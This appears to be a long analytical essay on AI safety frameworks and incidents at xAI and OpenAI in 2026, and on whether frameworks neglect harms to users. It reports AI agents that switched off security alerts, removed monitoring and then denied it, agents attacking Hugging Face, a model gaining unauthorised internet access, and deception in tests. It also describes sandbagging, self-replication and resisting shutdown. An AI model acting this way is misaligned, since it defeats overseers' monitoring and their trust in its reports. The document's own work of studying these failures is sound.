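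The same alarm could have caught the July fault within minutes. There may have been no edit to the prompt that night, so a reviewer who checked only edits could have missed the fault. But if xAI's account is right, the bot was receiving lines that were no longer in its approved instructions, and comparing the complete text with the approved version would have revealed them. Nobody would have had to judge whether the lines were dangerous, which matters because "keep it engaging" looks harmless and xAI itself needed experiments to identify the lines responsible.

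Testing in July would have given xAI a second chance to catch the problem, as long as it tested the bot with its full instructions and not the model alone. Suppose the retired lines made one reply in 200 hateful. A trial of 500 replies would have a 92% chance of producing at least one hateful reply, and a trial that included threads full of extremist posts would probably have a higher chance. Change control determines when the company tests, but someone still has to decide to include those threads and what counts as hateful, and a risk category would help with those decisions.

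Change control can also delay urgent edits to a prompt, such as the one OpenAI made late on a Sunday night to make GPT-4o less flattering. xAI could let engineers restore an earlier approved version at once and require the full procedure only for new text. In July this might have avoided the hours of delay between noticing the replies and freezing the account.

Neither review nor logging helps much when the company wants the behaviour. xAI chose the July directive about political incorrectness. It also instructed Ani, a flirtatious companion chatbot, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. A reviewer checking whether the right people had approved those instructions would presumably have passed them. xAI also released the image tools deliberately, after staff had warned about them. Someone would have needed the authority to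 block that release, and a risk category could have given them that authority only if Musk had accepted their decision.

Hateful output can also appear when nobody has changed anything. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 X was investigating Grok again, this time for racist posts it wrote in response to users' prompts. If Grok's instructions were the same as the week before, change control would not have caught the problem, and xAI could have found it first only by regularly testing the deployed bot.

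## Early signs of misalignment and who is responsible for them

Grok's posts did their harm in public within hours, but safety staff also worry about misbehaviour that does hardly any damage when it first appears. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two such cases at OpenAI in October 2026. In one, an employee asked an AI agent to prepare some test tasks without sending any messages about the work, and the agent also switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed a monitoring system while moving a program, then told the user that it hadn't. Neither agent hacked anything outside OpenAI.

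Both cases are misalignment signals, meaning observed behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as deception, unauthorised action or sycophancy. Researchers care less about the damage the behaviour has done than about what the model or its successor might do next.

### Small faults and large dangers

An agent that claims to have finished a spreadsheet when it hasn't may waste someone's afternoon. If a later model has the same tendency, and the company relies on that model to check others for dangerous behaviour, a false report could hide a failure of the company's protections.

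A more capable model may also be harder to catch. Suppose one model makes 100 false reports and reviewers catch 90 of them. Its successor makes only 50, but they are more convincing and reviewers catch ten. The company would record a drop from 90 false reports to ten, even though the number that nobody caught rose from ten to 40.

But many signals may be ordinary faults with no bearing on catastrophe. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the first October agent was told not to send Slack messages and interpreted this as covering monitoring notifications too. A literal-minded new employee might have done the same. If the agent misunderstood, the danger should shrink as models improve and make this mistake less often, but if it has a tendency to avoid monitoring, the danger will grow.

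How strongly a single incident suggests misalignment depends partly on how often a model without the suspected tendency would do the same thing by mistake. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model tends to avoid monitoring. They give it one task in which a model with that tendency would switch off the monitoring alerts 20% of the time, and a model without it would do so by mistake 2% of the time. If the model switches off the alerts, the researchers should raise their estimate from 10% to about 53%. If the mistake rate were 10% instead, they should raise it only to about 18%. They also need to know how many tasks the model has done, because a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks will happen about ten times in 100,000.

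The second October case is harder to explain as a misunderstanding because the agent denied what it had done, but language models often describe their own work wrongly without any sign of a plan. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid being monitored.

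Tests are also inconclusive, because a bad result may exaggerate the danger. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for, which it calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. However, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real work, so the scores still help the company compare models.

### Who takes up a false report

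Suppose a coding agent deletes two software tests that its program fails, then tells the customer that the program passed every test. At least five groups at the company that developed the agent could reasonably see the problem as their responsibility.

| Group | How it might see the problem | What it would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality | An unreliable feature | Count the complaints and fix the commonest cases |
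| Model behaviour | A breach of the rules on honesty | Train the model on honest reports and test it again |
| Alignment research | A possible tendency to deceive | Vary the task to find out when the model lies and why |
| Security | An agent that exceeded its permissions | Restrict what agents can delete and search the logs for similar cases |
| Framework team | A possible weakness in the safeguards | Check whether the safeguards still work if the model's reports are unreliable |

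All five responses are sensible, but one group's work can interfere with another's. The quickest way to reduce complaints may be to train the model against the false reports that customers noticed. That could make the model more honest, or it could teach it to make false reports that are harder to notice. Complaints would fall in both cases. The alignment researchers would want to keep a copy of the original model and find out which had happened.

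The classification also affects how urgent the problem seems. A product fault can usually wait for the next update, but doubt about the safeguards on a dangerous model might delay a release. Whoever first decides where to send the report therefore has a lot of influence, perhaps without realising it.

OpenAI defines alignment failure broadly and tests for five kinds: getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles to a task, taking improper actions, following unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking the principles of the Model Spec. The Spec discourages flattery, so the psychologist's finding arguably counts as an alignment failure. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. This gives alignment researchers some influence over training, though how much depends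 on how seriously the people who run it take a given sign.

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The attorney general of California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that he alleges the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The counts of six and 80 may cover different periods and kinds of event, and the company and the state each have an interest in how incidents are counted.

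### OpenAI's research categories

In April 2025, OpenAI included some of these behaviours in its Preparedness Framework among five research categories, rather than as Tracked Categories. Some of these research categories need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others do no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards that OpenAI relies on for the risks it tracks. For each category, OpenAI set out a potential response and promised to work out how the harm might happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible.

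| Research category | What the model could do | OpenAI's potential response | Only if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment | Yes |
| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in tests than in real conditions | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper estimate | No |
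| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources | Turn it into a Tracked Category | No |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive people, sabotage protections or collude with the models that oversee it | Require safeguards that withstand the behaviour | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat or develop a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government | No |

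The response to sandbagging has to apply to every model, because sandbagging could hide that a model has reached High. Suppose a score of 60% on a biology test suggests that a model is High. A model scores 45%, but the testers discover that it has been failing questions it can answer, and they estimate that its true score could be as high as 70%. Under OpenAI's response, they would either get the model to try properly or treat it as having scored 70%.

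The condition makes more sense for undermining safeguards, because a model too weak to cause severe harm doesn't need elaborate safeguards and so has less to undermine. But if a weaker model deceives people, this part of the framework requires no response, even though its stronger successor may inherit the tendency.

OpenAI's leading models have met the condition anyway, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, so it probably now exempts mainly smaller models. Meeting the condition still doesn't help the psychologist, because a chatbot that tells a deluded man he is right leaves every safeguard intact.

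Anthropic describes a model's behaviour in its alignment assessments and argues separately, in its Risk Reports, whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Its policy has a threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI, so evidence that a model had switched off its monitoring would bear directly on a risk the policy covers. At OpenAI, the same evidence would matter mainly because it weakens the company's case that it has made some other ability, such as hacking, safe. Anthropic's method is simpler for signs of sabotage, but it would not help the psychologist much more than OpenAI's. An alignment assessment could describe a model's flattery in detail, and the Risk Report could still leave it out because nobody expects it to lead to a catastrophe.

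### From the Hugging Face attack to stage reviews

OpenAI wasn't monitoring its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the question of which team should deal with a signal had not yet come up. Even after the attack, people had trouble working out what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, with six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

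OpenAI first responded by pausing some work on its most advanced models, including tasks in which the models could run code or reach the internet. It also added controls to reinforcement learning to discourage deception, attempts to bypass safeguards, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Infosecurity Magazine lists these measures in its summary of OpenAI's August announcement, which coincided with the decision to rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

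On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's account, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI responded to what the model had done without waiting for a test to place it above a new capability threshold, though it might have waited under a strict reading of the framework.

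Eight days later, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, like those Google DeepMind requires at its higher grade of harm. The guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* include investigations of misalignment incidents, so an unexplained signal could in principle delay training. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

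By November OpenAI had divided a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolation, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it. The model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and puts more weight on alignment as the model gains access to more systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

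These reviews give alignment researchers more chances to stop a model, the first of them months before launch, when a delay is less disruptive. Who conducts the reviews matters a great deal. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee "may" look at the decisions, but the advisory group has to judge the safeguards when a model reaches High in a Tracked Category. An alignment researcher who disagrees with a stage review may therefore have less recourse than the biologist has.

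### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in September. Engadget writes that the model reportedly showed more deception than its predecessors in internal tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that it did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given. In its November post, OpenAI named Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because the model needed "more time to meet our safety standards".

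This seems to be what the psychologist has been waiting for. Deception is not a Tracked Category, and OpenAI appears to have stopped a release because of the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. After the GPT-4o update, the company promised to block launches over a model's behaviour. If it was keeping that promise here, this is the first publicly known case of it doing so.

But GPT-6.1 Astra could presumably hack at least as well as its predecessor, and a model that can break into well-protected computers is much more dangerous if it also deceives people and goes beyond its instructions. The Preparedness Framework already requires safeguards against misalignment in such models, so OpenAI could have reached the same decision while caring only about catastrophic risk.

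Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which only one of the two concerns was present. For example, OpenAI might hold back a model that deceives people but is poor at hacking, or one that flatters users but obeys every security rule. Neither seems to have happened publicly. In the nearest cases, OpenAI instead released the models, GPT-5.1 Instant and the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, despite worse scores on users' wellbeing. But its trials with real users had looked reassuring or inconclusive, so these releases don't prove that it would never hold back a model over wellbeing.

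Signs of deception do not always keep a model from public use. The agents in the two October incidents were running GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which Engadget notes were already available to the public. OpenAI responded by making its monitoring harder to disable. That may have been proportionate, since it had seen one incident with each model, whereas the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was a higher level of deception across its tests.

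The psychologist could try to use this to her advantage, since OpenAI's framework counts lying to a user to appease them as a sign of misalignment. She could argue that a model that tells a deluded man what he wants to hear may also tell OpenAI's engineers what they want to hear, for instance that a safeguard works when it doesn't. Alignment researchers might well take an interest, but they would be treating the man's delusion as a warning about a different problem. OpenAI could then answer her argument by training the model to be strictly honest with engineers, even if it still flattered the public.

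### What the outside assessors may examine

Outside assessors could be another way for the psychologist to get her evidence considered. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described such assessments mainly as a check on the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. The four organisations that signed agreements in November 2026 will look more closely at how models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as their subjects. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the details of each agreement.

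| Assessor | Task | Possible connection with users' wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | None in the stated task |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only if such behaviour appears in that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It might find that a test for flattery is missing or weak |
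| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Only if OpenAI wants help with a behaviour that harms users |

None of the four task descriptions mentions users' wellbeing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most specific task. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. A model could pass that assessment even if it encouraged delusions in many conversations. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but its task is narrower.

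These priorities are understandable. OpenAI began the programme after its agents had attacked another company, and a team with four months can't investigate everything. Outsiders also have less need of special access to study flattery, because they can test a released chatbot themselves, as researchers did with GPT-4o and GPT-5. To see what a model does during training, they need OpenAI to give them access.

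OpenAI does test for users' wellbeing itself. Its August 2026 system card included a separate set of tests for users under 18. OpenAI runs its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way, whereas it tests dangerous abilities at the highest settings to find the most that the model can do. In September it published a benchmark for mental health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) calls the benchmark open, so other people can use it to see how a model scores. They can't use it to find out what OpenAI's managers did when they saw a bad score.

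Critics of the programme say the assessors will see too little even within their subjects. Sam Altman had promised them "employee-like access", but in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases the company approves the members of the assessors' teams.

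OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time. It also told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

The limits on reading Slack and talking to staff would matter especially for a problem like the psychologist's, which has no established test. An assessor who saw only the formal test results for the GPT-4o update, and not the Slack channel where staff reportedly discussed its sycophancy, might have found nothing wrong.

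Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but he notes that none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Those commitments include the May 2025 promise to block launches over a model's personality. Transluce may come closest to checking them, because it intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to tell it how test results affect release decisions. If those results include the tests on flattery and emotional reliance, Transluce could find out whether a bad score has ever delayed a launch.

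## Whether frameworks have narrowed what safety teams work on

In 2027 Transluce may learn whether a bad score for flattery has ever delayed a launch at OpenAI. If none has, one possible explanation is that safety frameworks have drawn people and attention away from such harms. The argument has four steps:

1. Staff can reliably stop a release only if a written rule makes a test or review launch-blocking.
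2. Frameworks contain such rules only for their tracked categories.
3. No equally binding rule covers other harms.
4. A company's people and priorities follow its binding rules.

The argument could support the weak conclusion that frameworks do nothing for staff like the psychologist, or the stronger one that frameworks leave them with less standing than they would otherwise have had.

The need for a written rule, and the lack of one for harms like flattery, support only the weak conclusion. If OpenAI had never published a framework, the psychologist would presumably still have had to persuade people without a rule to invoke. A framework that gives the biologist new powers leaves the psychologist worse off only by comparison. The strong conclusion requires evidence that the company moved people or attention away from harms like flattery, or failed to add people it would otherwise have added.

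### What can stop a release

The GPT-4o testers, Meta's child safety staff and X's safety teams all raised concerns that later looked justified, and each group was overruled on at least one important question. As far as outsiders can tell, none of them had a rule that made its objection a reason to stop a release. Their experience supports the claim that staff need such a rule.

These cases are a biased sample, though, because journalists and plaintiffs look for warnings that failed. If a tester talks a manager out of a harmful feature, nobody outside the company hears about it, so persuasion may work more often than the public cases suggest. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly over deception, which is not a tracked category. But its leaders could have decided otherwise, and staff can't count on their agreement. Even a written rule only holds a model back until OpenAI's leaders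 decide.

Developers choose which risks their frameworks track, and frameworks, almost by definition, block launches only over those risks. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, and Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation. xAI's framework led the company to test for sycophancy, but set no limit on it that would stop a release.

Equally binding rules do cover some harms outside the frameworks. OpenAI's ordinary tests for malicious use could have blocked the GPT-4o update, and most of what they check for is far from catastrophic. Companies also have to obey the law, and a lawyer who says that a release would be illegal may well have more influence than the biologist. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a study of which AI risks developers and researchers neglect, argues that companies probably prioritize discrimination, hate speech and illegal content because regulations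 cover them.

The claim is still roughly right, however, for the psychologist's own problem. OpenAI promised in May 2025 that a model's behaviour could block its launch, and it has tested for delusions and emotional reliance since October 2025. It then released GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored worse on emotional reliance than the model before it. No published rule set how bad the score had to be to block the release.

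### Whether people follow the rules

Developers rarely publish how many people work on each kind of harm. Even if they did, a fall in the share of staff working on a harm would not necessarily mean that fewer people worked on it. Suppose a company has 20 safety staff, 10 of whom work on harms to users. It adopts a framework and hires 30 more people, 25 for the tracked categories and 5 for harms to users. The share working on harms to users falls from 50% to 30%, although their number rises from 10 to 15.

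Whether the framework made the user group smaller depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have hired only ten people and divided them equally, the group would have had 15 members anyway. If it would have hired all 30 and divided them equally, the group would have had 25, so the framework left it with ten fewer people. An outsider who saw only the new organisation chart couldn't tell which case applied.

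The outside evidence is mostly reorganisations, departures and dismissals, most of it from OpenAI. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reports that one executive would now run both. The merger could bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, or it could make them less independent. It would affect the biologist as much as the psychologist, so it isn't evidence that one kind of safety work displaced the other.

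The disputed report about the Preparedness team came a few weeks later. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the reported disbanding as part of a restructuring, while Constantin records OpenAI's reply that the team remains. If a binding rule protected the people who work under it, this team should have been among the least likely in the company to be cut, because it assessed catastrophic risks.

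But a rule might keep work going even if the team doing it is disbanded. OpenAI has to test its frontier models for biological risk whether or not a Preparedness team exists. If the company broke up a group that studied emotional dependence, the framework would not require anyone to continue that group's work. This is a more modest version of the claim that people follow rules, and it fits what is known about OpenAI, which has named research leaders for all three tracked categories.

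Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, also worked on severe risks. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that Wang co-led the programme on safety cases and Balesni tested models for misalignment. Balesni and Korbak also worked on keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with that person.

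According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say they had warned colleagues that new designs could make AI systems harder to understand or control. They deny leaking the designs to the press and say they coordinated with board members and top executives when they spoke to outsiders. The reason for the dismissals is disputed, but working on the most severe risks did not protect the researchers' jobs.

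The letter also suggests another possible reason why safety teams concentrate on catastrophe. Its writers had worked on the problem for years at OpenAI and other organisations, and they write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Many people join these companies because they fear what very capable AI might do. Such people would probably write a framework about catastrophic risk, and would spend most of their time on it even without one. If so, abolishing the framework would not lead anyone else to join the psychologist's work.

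### The executive who opposed adult content

Ryan Beiermeister was the vice-president who led OpenAI's product policy team, which writes rules and safeguards for the use of the company's products. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that she told colleagues she opposed the plan. She also thought OpenAI had protections that were too weak against child exploitation material and against teenagers seeing adult content.

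OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence, for what it said was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the *Journal* that the accusation was "absolutely false". Thubron reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her views on the adult mode or any other issue she might have raised. Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide between the two accounts.

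If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissal was unrelated to the adult mode. If that account was a pretext, the dismissal would be a serious case of retaliation, but the framework would still be an unlikely cause. Altman had announced the feature himself, and Thubron suggests a commercial motive, since OpenAI expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 and the adult entertainment industry is worth close to $200 billion.

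The case is better evidence about the formal weight OpenAI gives these harms than about how many people work on them. Beiermeister was a vice-president whose job covered the subject, and OpenAI's advisory council on well-being had also asked the company to reconsider the plan. Neither she nor the council could require OpenAI to prove that its age checks worked before the launch. A biologist with the same doubts about the safeguards on a model rated High could ask the Safety Advisory Group to assess those safeguards.

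### New work on users' wellbeing

Since mid-2025, OpenAI has done more to address harms to users. It has consulted outside experts, built tests for delusions and emotional reliance, and trained employees to review worrying conversations. The *Preparedness Framework* was in force throughout, so it evidently didn't prevent this work.

Most of this growth came after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 and newspapers began to report on users' delusions. Outside pressure therefore seems to have changed OpenAI's priorities without any change to its framework. The growth is limited, because outside experts and council members are not permanent staff and can't delay or block a model's release. It also came late, and a critic could argue that OpenAI would have hired people for this work in 2024 if it had not had the framework. Nothing the company has published rules this out.

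OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in April 2025 is still the best evidence at the company that frameworks have narrowed what safety teams work on. The change narrowed the framework and ended OpenAI's regular measurement of that risk. It would also have narrowed the safety teams' mandate if the people who had measured persuasion moved to other work, but OpenAI said it would continue to study the subject.

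Anthropic's history is evidence against such narrowing. It developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, a year before it published its framework, and at the end of 2025 it was still publishing tests of how its models handle conversations about suicide. It may have assigned fewer people to such work than it would have without the framework, but it continued the work.

### Companies without a framework

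In the known cases, companies without frameworks don't seem to have handled everyday harms better, though one would expect them to if frameworks drew staff away from those harms. Character Technologies had no framework that METR counted, and it faced some of the earliest lawsuits over chatbots and children. Meta's child safety staff lost their argument over parental controls a year before Meta published a framework. xAI had only a draft framework when Grok praised Hitler.

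But these companies may differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in other ways. A developer that cares little about safety is less likely to write a framework and also less likely to protect its users, so the comparison could make frameworks look harmless even if they did some damage. A fairer comparison would look at the same company before and after it adopted a framework. Meta is the closest example, and its problems with romantic chatbots began before it had a framework and continued afterwards.

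xAI's tiny AI safety team is a reminder that a company can neglect catastrophic risks and ordinary harms at the same time. How much a company invests in safety altogether may matter more than how it divides the investment.

### Talk of extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics make a similar claim about public debate, arguing that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this into separate causal claims and finds the links weak. In one version, the warnings increase hype about AI and investment in it, which draws attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made people invest in AI and the investment made them worry about where it might lead. It adds that even if the warnings did increase investment, investors' enthusiasm need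 not stop anyone from working on present harms. It does accept that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate risks such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious the harms would be.

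Headlines about existential risk raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by less in the third, where the rise was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% level about three would appear significant by chance even if none were true.

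One result does suggest some distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. That experiment had only American participants and asked each of them to rate more statements, so it was not an exact replication. Still, a strong distraction effect would probably have appeared more consistently. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

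Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of public debate. Even a perfect experiment on readers couldn't show what happens inside a company. A reader can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but an engineer assigned to a biological test can't build a test for delusions at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, notes this limitation. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they leave open whether institutions neglect present harms when they set agendas, award funding and choose experts.

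Public opinion seems to be a poor guide to how safety teams are staffed. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, likewise argues that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Yet developers wrote their frameworks about weapons, hacking and loss of control. If they had followed public opinion, mental health would have been a tracked category.

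Public concern can still reach a company through laws, lawsuits and customers, and it may then help both kinds of safety work. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology sector's growth. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety, says the issue has made safety part of a conversation that used to be about beating China. Some measures these campaigners want, such as transparency and tests before release, would also help against catastrophic risks. A company that had to build an independent audit for children's products could extend it to other tests more cheaply than it could build a new one.

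### The case for a wider scope

Even if frameworks haven't taken staff away from work on other harms, safety teams could still be working on too few of them. Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, offer the most systematic evidence for this. They are concerned with addiction to chatbots and with deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they leave the work to AI. They searched the technical documents for seven model families, including OpenAI's, Google's, Anthropic's and Meta's, for words connected with various risks. Between 2022 and 2025, developers regularly covered discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and false information, but said much less about how relying on AI affects people's minds.

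The results for academic research were more lopsided. Of about 18,000 papers at the leading AI conferences of 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety. Only ten concerned cognitive or mental health, including two about addiction and none about deskilling. If all ten count as safety papers, they make up at most one in 200. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it could have missed papers that use other terms, but it would have had to miss a great many to alter the imbalance much.

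This is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't suggest that the frameworks caused it. The most common subjects at the conferences were false information and discrimination or hate speech, which most frameworks don't track. Papers on malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks, were much rarer. Developers' documents fit the critics' view better, since they covered weapons and cybersecurity more in the last two years of the survey, when most of the frameworks appeared. But the researchers counted any discussion of a risk, so their counts don't show how many people worked on it.

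Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect, which they say rest heavily on their own perceptions. One is regulation, and another is that companies have commercial reasons to fix what makes customers uncomfortable. Some harms, such as violent images, are also easier to identify than others, such as a slow weakening of memory. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and universities tend to follow the industry, which has most of the money and computing power. Safety frameworks are not among the five reasons. The commercial reason may be especially strong for addiction, since a company that persuades people to use its chatbot less gives up some of its business.

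A different case for widening comes from engineers and philosophers who study how to keep aircraft, power stations and other dangerous systems safe. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the University of York, explains that this field traditionally tries to prevent physical harm. People agree that deaths and injuries are bad, investigators can count them, and older systems couldn't do much other damage. Chatbots can also cause psychological harm, so the draft proposes that safety assessments cover this too.

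Safety engineering has widened the range of harms it covers before, when it added environmental damage. It has also studied some psychological problems for years, but mainly as causes of physical harm. Aircraft designers, for example, worry about overloaded pilots because they may crash. Fearnley and colleagues want engineers to treat mental harm as important in itself. OpenAI's framework is closer to the older practice, because it mentions lying to please a user only as a sign that a capable model might be misaligned. Under the York proposal, a psychologist could treat a user's delusions as a harm in themselves, without having to argue that they are a sign of some other danger.

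The draft defines psychological harm broadly enough to include passing frustration as well as mental illness. This definition can still work because safety engineers require only that a system's risk be acceptable, given how likely and how severe the harm is. A chatbot that often annoys people could therefore pass, while one that occasionally makes them psychotic might not. OpenAI's severity criterion, by contrast, excludes less severe risks before anyone asks whether the company could reduce them cheaply.

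Fearnley and colleagues do not want safety engineers to take on systemic harms, meaning widespread damage to communities or institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. These harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and economics, so testing a model's output can't show how large they will be. If this is right, the draft supports the critics on only some of the harms that frameworks leave out. The wider scope would include sycophancy, emotional dependence and sexualised chat with minors, but mostly not political persuasion. An antisemitic post could count for the distress it causes a reader, but not for what thousands of such posts do to a society.

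### The case for a narrow scope

Developers defend the short lists of risks in their frameworks partly on grounds of focus. Fearnley and colleagues quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine making the American workplace safety agency, which protects people from physical injury, responsible for discrimination and laid-off workers too. It might do all three jobs worse. A framework does face this danger if its review group has to consider every risk before every major launch. But the comparison only supports limiting what each group is responsible for, because employers still have to obey laws against discrimination, which other agencies enforce.

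Different risks also need different experts. A virologist has no particular skill at recognising mania, and if OpenAI told the people who run its biological tests to study emotional dependence as well, they would probably do it badly. So it makes sense to have separate teams with separate methods. But that doesn't explain why only one of the teams should be able to hold back a release, because a psychologist's expertise is as relevant to a chatbot's conversations as a biologist's is to its advice on pathogens.

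The difficulty of measuring these harms is a stronger defence, though it has weakened. In 2023 a developer could reasonably say that nobody knew how to test a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user. Since then OpenAI and others have published tests for conversations about delusions and self-harm. The York draft also shows how engineers could adapt an existing method, the bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text. The left side lists the event's causes and the measures that might prevent it, such as more adversarial testing. The right side lists its consequences and the measures that might reduce them, such as a limit on how many messages a user can send in a given time.

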